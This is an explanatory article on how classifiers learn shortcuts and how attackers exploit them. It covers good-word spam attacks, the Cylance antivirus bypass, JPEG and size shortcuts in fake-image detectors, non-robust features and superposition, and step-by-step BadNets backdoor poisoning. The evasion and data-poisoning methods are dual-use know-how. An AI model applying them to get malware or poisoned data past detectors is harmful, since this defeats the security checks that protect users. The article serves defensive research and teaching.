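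The researchers also used the rules to repair the models by building balanced groups of examples and retraining the last layer on them. This raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set where judging sentences by their shared words leads to wrong answers.

The edits are less precise than swapping two markers on an X-ray, because replacing "never opens" with "stays closed all year" also changes the length and several other words. A control edit that left "never" in place would help here too. The test measures the effect of removing a cue, but an attacker will often want to add one, so a developer worried about attacks would also need to insert each confirmed cue into new examples and count how many predictions change.

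## Malware, spam and fake-image detectors

Spam, malware, hidden instructions for language models and generated images passed off as photographs all come from people who choose the detector's input and benefit from its mistakes. Spammers have exploited learned shortcuts in practice. The best-documented malware case is a demonstration on a commercial antivirus product. The evidence on generated images comes mostly from laboratory tests.

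### Good words in spam

Early statistical spam filters added up the evidence from individual words, much like the log-odds calculation for birds and backgrounds. A common type called naive Bayes gives each word the weight

weight = ln(probability of the word in spam / probability of the word in legitimate email)

and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a word has a probability of 0.1% in spam and 2% in legitimate email. Its weight is −3.0, so five such words would get a message through even if its score had been 14 above the threshold. The message is still spam, so these words are spurious features, and anyone can add them.

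Spammers were already exploiting such correlations by 2005. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, described adding "good words", which are typical of legitimate email, as one of the most common techniques for getting past filters. To measure its effect, Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which uses a form of logistic regression, on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. At the same rate of false alarms, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. But its strongest good word supplied 63% of the change needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A spammer who could find the strongest words could therefore exploit the more accurate filter more easily.

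The next table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| What the spammer has | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public texts and a collection of spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| Replies to about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Replies to about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Lowd and Meek explain that many spam messages already contained random words, which is further evidence that spammers were using such tricks. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposed defence that treats common words as neutral, because an attacker can easily guess that they appear in someone's email. Words specific to one person's email would keep their weight.

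Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. With up to 100 good words added to each message, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After they retrained the filters on messages altered in this way, both blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as before the attack. Using a good word in spam weakens its link with legitimate email, so a filter that keeps learning from correctly labelled spam stops treating the word as a sign of legitimate email. However, the researchers tested the retrained filters on words from the same lists. A spammer could look for new ones, so the outcome depends on whether filters are retrained faster than spammers find new words.

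### A trusted program's text in malware

In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that uses a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. The researchers found that the product relied heavily on text inside files and was biased in favour of a particular video game. They added text from the game's program to malicious files. The malware still worked as before, but the product was likely to accept it.

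According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official warning about the flaw, gives the reported success rate as about 85%. Cylance's own tests produced a rate of 50%. According to the warning, an attacker would need little effort at either rate, since they could try another file.

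It is less clear that the model learned this bias from skewed training data. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms, so the shortcut may have come partly from a deliberate design choice. But Skylight Cyber reported in a September update to *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that many other games worked just as well. This suggests that the model treated text from games in general as a sign that a file was safe, unless Cylance had whitelisted those games too.

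Skylight Cyber published the flaw without first telling Cylance, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). Cylance disputed the description of the method as a "universal bypass" and released a patch within three days. The company said it had added controls to detect tampering, strengthened the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. It called the vulnerability "fully remediated", but Skylight Cyber said in September that the method still worked on the home edition.

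The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working, but thought attackers could almost certainly still tamper with the remaining features. It advised developers to keep using other kinds of detection alongside machine learning. Its warning does not mention any criminal use of the method. The case shows that outsiders could find and exploit a shortcut in a product that customers relied on, but not how often attackers do so.

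### Shortcuts in security research

Developers may miss such weaknesses if their tests contain the same correlations as their training data. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences and found spurious correlations in six of them. The true number may be higher, because the reviewers often couldn't tell whether a paper had this problem if it didn't try to explain its model's decisions. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading their list of ten common mistakes before designing an experiment.

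Researchers who study Android malware often get apps from AndroZoo, a collection drawn from many app stores. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten antivirus programs come from Chinese stores. A researcher who ignores this difference may end up with safe apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese stores.

Arp and colleagues trained classifiers on two datasets. Both contained the same 10,000 safe apps from Google Play, but the 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese stores in the first dataset and from Google Play in the second. A classifier using the features of DREBIN, a malware detector, caught 96.4% of the malware in the first dataset but only 84.6% in the second. Its overall accuracy fell much less, from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were safe.

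Malware on Google Play may be harder to detect because it has already passed the store's checks. But the web address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as safe, which is more direct evidence that the classifier was recognising the store. Anyone can add this address to an app, and because the classifier was linear, doing so would lower the app's malware score by a fixed amount. Arp and colleagues did not test how many malicious apps would evade detection this way.

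Another of their experiments, which comes closer to measuring an attack, tested two methods for identifying a program's author from its code, using 1,632 files by 204 competitors in a programming contest. Many competitors pasted a personal template into every entry and left much of it unused. When the researchers removed unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. An author who wanted to stay anonymous could do the same without changing what the program does. After the researchers retrained the methods without the unused code, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level, so the methods could have relied much more on the rest of the code.

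### Compression and size in fake-image detectors

A detector of generated images must rely on traces too faint for a person to see. Saving or resizing a file also leaves faint traces, so the detector is prone to shortcuts that would not matter to a model that recognizes objects. JPEG shrinks files by discarding fine detail, while PNG keeps every pixel unchanged. In many datasets, the real photographs are JPEGs of various sizes and the generated images are PNGs of a few fixed sizes.

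In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues used the large dataset GenImage to test whether detectors learn this difference. Even light compression made detectors much more likely to call generated images real. But compression might have erased the traces of generation, so this result alone did not prove that the detectors had learned to recognise JPEGs.

The researchers therefore also compressed real photographs, which have no such traces to erase. One detector classified 80.5% of these photographs as real before compression, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression, so it was treating compression as a sign that a picture was real.

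Detectors also learned to rely on image size. They made more mistakes on real photographs that were about as large as the generated images in their training data. A detector can detect size even if it first shrinks every picture to the same dimensions, because larger pictures shrink more, which leaves different traces.

If a detector has learned to associate JPEG compression with real photographs, an attacker can exploit this by saving a generated image as a JPEG, which hardly changes how it looks. Someone could also use the association to help discredit a genuine photograph, by circulating an uncompressed copy that the detector labels as fake. Social media platforms compress and resize pictures automatically, so a generated image may get past a detector without anyone trying to fool it, which makes deliberate attacks hard to recognise.

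### Telling a shortcut from lost evidence

Grommelt and colleagues' test on real photographs separates two ways in which compression can help a fake. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, turn this idea into a general measure. If C(x) is a detector's score for image x, from 0 for real to 1 for generated, and T is a change such as compression, then

score shift = C(T(x)) − C(x)

If a change to the images only destroys evidence, the scores of real images rise towards 0.5 and those of generated images fall towards it, so the two average shifts roughly cancel out. They do not cancel out if the detector has learned to treat the change as a sign of one class.

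To test the measure, the researchers trained three detectors on 800 real and 800 generated images with different compression patterns. The table shows the average score shifts over a range of JPEG quality levels.

| Compression in the training data | Shift for real images | Shift for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random compression of both | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Real images only | −0.49 | −0.57 |
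| Generated images only | +0.62 | +0.25 |

The last two detectors were meant to differ only in which class the researchers had compressed, and compression pushed their scores in opposite directions. This is strong evidence that the skew in the training data caused the shortcut. An attacker therefore has to know the direction of the skew, because compressing a fake would make the third detector more likely to flag it.

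Ricker and colleagues examined six published detectors under six kinds of image change, including compression, resizing and rotation. None was completely unbiased. Compression moved AIDE's scores towards "real", yet the detector's average accuracy on one pair of datasets went up, which would have hidden the shortcut.

A developer needs to know whether a fake got through because the detector relied on a shortcut or because compression destroyed the evidence, though an attacker doesn't. The developer can reduce a shortcut by balancing the training data but may be unable to recover lost evidence. The cause isn't always clear. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), detectors failed on a set of screenshots after doing well on a dataset where a file's JPEG settings alone revealed whether it was real. They may have failed because they had lost a compression cue or because the screenshots were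 too different from their training images.

### What correcting the data does to accuracy

Grommelt and colleagues corrected the training data by choosing real photographs with one compression setting and a narrow range of sizes, then compressing the generated images in the same way. Although this left less than a quarter of the original examples, average accuracy across the eight generators in GenImage rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another.

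Detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size. Image size had probably inflated their earlier scores. Removing a shortcut can therefore improve a detector while lowering its score on a test where the shortcut still works.

Researchers have since tried to match real and generated images more closely. One method passes a photograph through part of an image generator, which produces a nearly identical picture with traces of generation. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that the rebuilt pictures contain more fine detail than the originals, which had lost some of theirs, possibly to JPEG compression. This creates a new skew, from which a detector can learn that fine detail means "fake".

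Their method copies the finest detail from the original photograph into the rebuilt one and then blends the two. On a version of GenImage with compressed fakes, a detector trained this way scored 95.5%, compared with 86.2% for the same network trained on ordinary rebuilt pictures. Eight published detectors scored between 50.3% and 84.7% on this test, where guessing would score 50%. Compression probably does not explain all their errors, since their training data did not include images from many of the generators.

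Recompressing every image is not a reliable fix either. Images that were already JPEGs would then have been compressed twice and the others once, and a detector can learn that difference too. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a dataset in which recompressing only the generated images weakened the shortcut but did not remove it.

A detector can be sensitive to file format even if it has never trained on generated images. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an existing vision-language model to score each picture by whether it was closer to descriptions of generated images or of real ones. Changing only the size and format of real photographs shifted the scores, so the researchers measured these shifts and subtracted them. They tested detectors on different pairings of formats for real and generated images. With the least favourable pairing,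 their method had an average AUC of 94.6%, compared with at most 91.1% for existing detectors. These are good results for ordinary format changes, but an attacker could combine several changes and keep trying until a picture passed as real.

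## Adversarial examples as predictive but fragile features

Like detectors of generated images, ordinary image classifiers use patterns too faint for people to see. In 2019, researchers at MIT proposed that these patterns explain many adversarial examples. In their account, an attacker who imperceptibly alters a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog" has often added faint patterns that also help the classifier recognise real dogs. An adversarial example would then resemble an attack on a shortcut, and better training data might prevent both, depending on where the faint patterns come from.

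### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function φ that turns an input into a number. It might measure how furry an animal looks or how strongly a faint pattern of pixels appears. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

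- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y · φ(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. E means the average over the data distribution, so the feature has to agree with the label on average.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful if E[min y · φ(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. The minimum is over every change δ that the attacker may make, so the feature has to agree with the label on average even after the worst permitted change to each input.
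- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful, with ρ clearly above 0, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

Faint patterns tend to be non-robust because they vary little from picture to picture. Suppose a feature measures the strength of one fixed pattern, which has a standard deviation of s. Rescaling the feature to unit variance divides it by s, so a change of ℓ2 size ε can lower its average agreement with the label from ρ to ρ − ε/s. In an invented example with ε = 0.5, a bold pattern with s = 5 and ρ = 0.5 still has an agreement of 0.4 after the attack, while a faint pattern with s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8 drops to −0.2. The faint pattern predicts the label better on unaltered pictures, so standard training would tend to give it more weight.

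Adversarial training minimises the average of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), the highest loss that a permitted change δ can cause on each example. Relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse therefore raises the training loss, even if the feature predicts the label on unmodified data.

### Pictures that teach through invisible patterns

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real data contain useful, non-robust features, which the definitions alone do not show. They first tried to build a training set without such features. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, which should make it rely mostly on robust features. For each training picture x, they took an unrelated picture and altered it in 1,000 small steps to minimise ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂, where x′ is the altered picture and g is the list of numbers produced by the network's last internal layer. This made the layer's output for x′ almost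 the same as for x. They then gave x′ the label of x. Because the starting picture was unrelated to that label, features that the network did not use should no longer have predicted it.

They then trained a new network on these pictures in the standard way. As a control, they built another set using a standard network instead of the adversarially trained one. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with and without attacks of limited ℓ2 size.

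| Training method and pictures | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 | Attack up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, pictures built with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, pictures built with the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training produced a fairly robust network when the training pictures were made using an adversarially trained network, so the training method alone does not cause the vulnerability. But the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

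Their better-known experiment instead left only the non-robust features useful for predicting the labels. They altered each training picture, within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, until a standard network gave it a chosen target label, then relabelled it with that target. In one version the target was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". To a person, these sets look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The researchers trained new networks on them and tested those networks on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures. They repeated the experiment on a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine kinds of animal.

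| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more convincing than the random-target result, even though its accuracy is lower. With random targets, the attack can add a small amount of robust evidence for the target to each picture, and a network could learn from that. When Ilyas and colleagues made the altered pictures with an adversarially trained network, which should have supplied few non-robust features, a new network trained on the random-target version still classified 25.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

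In the next-class version, the visible features of the training images are paired with the wrong labels, so a network that learned from shapes would label a real cat as a deer. The new network gave 16.2% of test images the next-class label and 43.7% the correct label, so it must have learned largely from the invisible changes. It was also 44% accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected separately.

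Non-robust features could also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the next-class pictures. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also the most easily fooled by attacks built for the original network, as one would expect if the networks shared non-robust features.

### Nakkiran's reply

An attack can also succeed without using any pattern that helps with ordinary pictures. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such attacks by requiring them to fool one network and leave ten similar networks unaffected. The attack minimised

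(loss of the attacked network on the target label) + (average loss of the ten other networks on the correct label)

Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a newly trained network that had not been used to create them, and finally repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack. The last two columns show how the retrained network labelled ordinary test images.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Retrained network gives the correct label | Retrained network gives the next-class label |
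|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks fooled the original network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one. A network trained on the attacked images learned nothing useful from them, because it learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels. Nakkiran calls such weaknesses bugs because they are specific to one trained network and don't come from the data.

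A second demonstration used a task whose data had no fragile pattern to learn. The pictures were entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9 on this task. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

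Nakkiran also calls the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous", because every data distribution has features that meet it. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. For example, digital photographs store brightness in whole steps, so one could define a feature that measures a bird's shape in any picture made of whole steps and returns the opposite value in any other picture. On real photographs this feature works as well as the shape itself, but an attacker allowed to change one pixel by half a step can reverse it. It therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although its existence tells us nothing about birds or photographs.

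Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they never meant to rule out bugs. They claim that useful features cause at least part of the vulnerability, so fixing bugs will not be enough. They add that Nakkiran's attacks do not transfer between models, and that models learn nothing useful from training on them, which fits their view that attacks transfer because models share features. They also deny that the dataset is the only cause, since a network may fail to learn a non-robust feature that the data contain.

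They accept a related criticism of their definition from another commentator, Gabriel Goh. The definition allows a "non-robust feature" to be a useful, robust feature combined with a useless, fragile one. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the next-class pictures would link the robust part to the wrong label and fail on ordinary pictures. The trained network did not fail in this way.

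Nakkiran is right about the definition, but the experiments do not depend on it. They show directly that the changes a standard attack makes contain information that helps classify new pictures. It is less clear how much a network prefers that information over visible shapes. Engstrom and colleagues point out that their network learned more from the invisible changes, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version the retrained network gave the next-class label more often than the correct one.

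### Features that depend on the training method

A feature might be useful only to a network that learns from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with three methods that learn from images without labels: contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match two altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, trained networks on each, and added a simple classifier on top. They then divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images.

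The lowest of these ratios across the three methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Adversarial examples transferred well between different supervised networks but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" and not real features.

This does not refute the claim from the earlier experiments, which was only that the features help to predict labels. A network trained to fill in missing patches is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful only for telling cats from dogs. The result also suggests that an attacker's substitute model should use the same training method as the target.

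### How many attacks exploit features

Both features and bugs exist, so it matters which of them an ordinary attack uses. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimate this by showing each successful adversarial example to four more networks. These have the same design and training as the attacked network but different random starting weights. The researchers calculate

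score = (distance between the four networks' average outputs on the original and altered picture) / (typical distance for two real pictures from the two classes)

A score near 1 means that the other networks assign the altered picture to the target class, so the attack probably used a shared feature. A score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network. In the table, which covers networks trained on CIFAR-10, scores below 0.10 count as bugs.

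| Network | ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that are bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

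As attacks get stronger, they go from mostly exploiting bugs to nearly always exploiting features. The shares depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, bugs make up only 23.1% of the attacks on the standard network at a limit of 1/255. They also describe what one attack method finds, not which weaknesses exist. Nakkiran's ℓ∞ attacks, with a limit of 8/255, succeeded through bugs 98.6% of the time, even though an ordinary attack of that strength almost never uses them.

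The distinction matters in practice because some defences work mainly against bugs. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the correct label to 86% of pictures that exploited bugs, compared with 4.5% of those from an ordinary attack. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that still work after a small disturbance, raised accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to manipulate a feature stayed at 0.013 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. This supports the MIT group's argument that repairing bugs leaves much of the problem in place.

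One weakness of the score is that the four extra networks share the attacked network's design and training pictures, so they could also share a quirk that would not help with new data. Crawford and colleagues partly address this by repeating the next-class experiment. A new network classified 33.4% of test images correctly after training on ordinary attacks, but only 7.8% after training on attacks built not to transfer.

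They also made their own version of the training set that was supposed to contain only robust features. A network trained on it had 2.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks were bugs, so the network had apparently learned new non-robust features from those images. Editing the data this way is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training.

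### Superposition

How a network stores features may explain why many tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a different answer. A layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more features if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The cost is interference, because activating one feature slightly changes the reading of every feature that overlaps with it. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, the reading for feature j is

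aⱼ + (sum over all other features i of aᵢ × overlap of vᵢ and vⱼ)

An ordinary picture activates few features, so the sum of their overlaps stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "dog" by 0.5, although each contributes only 0.005.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each one is active less often, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

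The evidence from a real image network, ResNet-18, is less direct because nobody can yet control or directly measure its superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's output into separate features, reconstructed the outputs of adversarially trained networks more accurately. This could mean that the features in those networks overlapped less. Attacks also increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if they worked through many small overlaps.

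Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial classification task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. This let them recalculate the correct label after every attack. When the internal layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical).

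When the inputs in this task are independent, the data contain no spurious feature, because every input number helps determine the label. The network is still vulnerable because it compresses these core features too tightly to read them separately. With independent inputs, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations between inputs forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, and 98% transferred. Correlations in training data may therefore help an attack transfer even when they do not cause the vulnerability.

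In image classifiers, the overlaps explained attacks well only when the researchers made the last layer very narrow. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is always the cause.

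Non-robust features and superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping directions, may be parts of the same explanation for adversarial examples. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features in all four settings tested. A network that stores fewer features needs less overlap between them. The result is partly built into the design, since the strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones. The network also only had to reconstruct its input, so the faint features did not predict any label. Nobody has yet shown the same process in a real classifier.

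### Is a non-robust feature a spurious correlation?

The word "shortcut" makes the two easy to confuse. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists three meanings: a feature that fails when the data change, one whose link with the label is not causal, and one that an adversary can easily disturb. A feature can fit one of these without fitting the others.

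Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, while whether it is non-robust depends on how large a change the attacker may make. All four combinations are possible:

| | A small change cannot reverse it | A small change can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | The shape of a bird | Faint traces that an image generator leaves in its pictures |
| Spurious feature | Water behind a bird | Faint traces of compression in real photographs |

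A non-robust feature is therefore not necessarily spurious, and it need not come from a skewed sample. The clearest evidence is that these features work on new data. If the faint patterns in CIFAR-10 had been accidents of its 50,000 training images, they would not have helped a network classify the test images or the separately collected CIFAR-10.1.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random targets on five sets of medical images and found the same result. On new images from the same sources, networks trained this way reached 59% accuracy in a tissue-classification task, where guessing would score 11%, and 82% in a pneumonia task, where guessing would score 50%.

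But a feature that predicts well on fresh data from the same source is not necessarily a core feature. The hospital markers on chest X-rays also predicted pneumonia in new scans from the same hospitals, then failed on scans from Indiana. When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise corrupted the test images, the accuracy of networks that had learned only non-robust features fell almost to chance on most of the datasets. A core feature could fail this way too, because blurring can erase a faint sign of disease as easily as a faint trace of the scanner.

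Some non-robust features are probably spurious. Nakkiran suggests that an attack meant to make a classifier label a dog as an aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Engstrom and colleagues describe a network that learns to associate green backgrounds with frogs. For most of the patterns that attacks exploit, nobody knows whether they come from the object, its surroundings or the camera.

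Labels such as "spurious" can hide uncertainty about whether fragile patterns are related to the objects in an image. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. On 10.0% of them, which the paper calls the "spurious set", the standard network was right and the adversarially trained one was wrong. Removing fine detail from those photographs cut the standard network's accuracy on them from 100% to 23.7%. This shows that the network depended on fragile patterns, but not that the patterns were unrelated to the objects.

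On another 4.3% of the photographs, only the adversarially trained network was right, and Zhang and colleagues argue that fragile patterns had misled the standard one. But when they transplanted the fine detail from these photographs into others, the standard network gave the others the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. An attacker could not use such patterns as a natural backdoor, because a backdoor has to work on many pictures.

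Networks learn both non-robust and spurious features because they lower the training loss, and networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones. An attacker can use either kind to change the output without changing the correct label. Anyone can find and replace a spurious background, but finding the right invisible change to exploit a non-robust feature usually takes a copy of the model, a good substitute for it or many queries.

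### What better data can fix

If a correlation comes from skewed sampling, a developer can remove it by collecting the missing cases. Once half the waterbirds and half the landbirds appear on water, the background has a weight of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the model gains nothing by using it. More data of the same kind does not remove a faint pattern that is correlated with the label everywhere. If the pattern is right 70% of the time in the world, its weight is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 however many pictures the developer collects. A larger dataset may even increase the model's reliance on the pattern, as it did for the networks that moved from a digit's shape to its watermarks.

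Many weak patterns can together outweigh one strong feature. Suppose a network uses an animal's shape, which is right 99% of the time and has a weight of 4.60. It also uses ten independent faint patterns, which are each right 70% of the time and have a combined weight of 8.47. On ordinary pictures, about seven of the ten patterns agree with the correct label, and using them makes the network more accurate. If an attacker reverses all ten, the total becomes 4.60 − 8.47 = −3.87, and the probability of the correct label falls to 2% even though the shape still points to it. Every correlation in this example is real, so a perfectly representative dataset would not prevent the attack.

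Collecting images from more cameras, hospitals or countries should weaken the patterns that differ between them. Varied image quality may also help. Mouton and colleagues, who did not train their networks on corrupted images, say that doing so might narrow the gap between robust and non-robust features. For patterns that hold everywhere, the developer has to create counterexamples because collected data will not contain them. Adversarial training does this by reversing the patterns while keeping the correct labels. In the tissue-classification task, it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 88.6% to 76.1% but raised accuracy on corrupted images from 24.9% to 45.8%.

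Better data can also prevent some bugs. The network trained on Nakkiran's black and white pictures became fragile by fitting wrong labels, so correcting them would have helped. Superposition is harder to address through data because it also depends on how much a network has to store in a limited space. A remedy for shortcuts could even make superposition worse. Weight decay reduced reliance on rare spurious patterns, but Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay left an image classifier with fewer effective dimensions, and attacks on it then followed the overlaps between features more closely.

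## Backdoors as planted correlations

An attacker who can write to the training data can plant a correlation instead of searching for one that arose by accident. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* classes data poisoning as a deliberate way to create a sampling-induced spurious correlation. The backdoor is then the shortcut the model learns from this correlation, and the attacker can pick a trigger that is easy to add to any input.

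### The basic attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and then checks its accuracy on private test images. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor in the MNIST digit classifier as follows:

1. Choose a trigger. One of theirs was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST images.
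2. Copy a share of the training images and add the trigger to the copies.
3. Give the copies the label the attacker wants, for example by labelling every marked 1 as a 5.
4. Train the network on the original images and the marked copies together.
5. Measure clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmarked test images, and the attack success rate on marked ones.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. The backdoored networks' error on unmarked images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, so the customer's check would not have revealed the backdoor. At least 99.91% of marked test images received the attacker's label.

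The wrong labels force the network to learn the trigger. A marked copy still shows a 1, and thousands of ordinary 1s have the label "1", so the network can't predict the label "5" from the shape alone. It can predict it from the pixel, and because no ordinary image contains that pixel, nothing in the training data contradicts the link between the pixel and the label "5".

The researchers also attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on which of three stickers they used, the detector classified 90.3% to 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. But with one sticker, accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The researchers also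 put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

### Backdoors with correct labels

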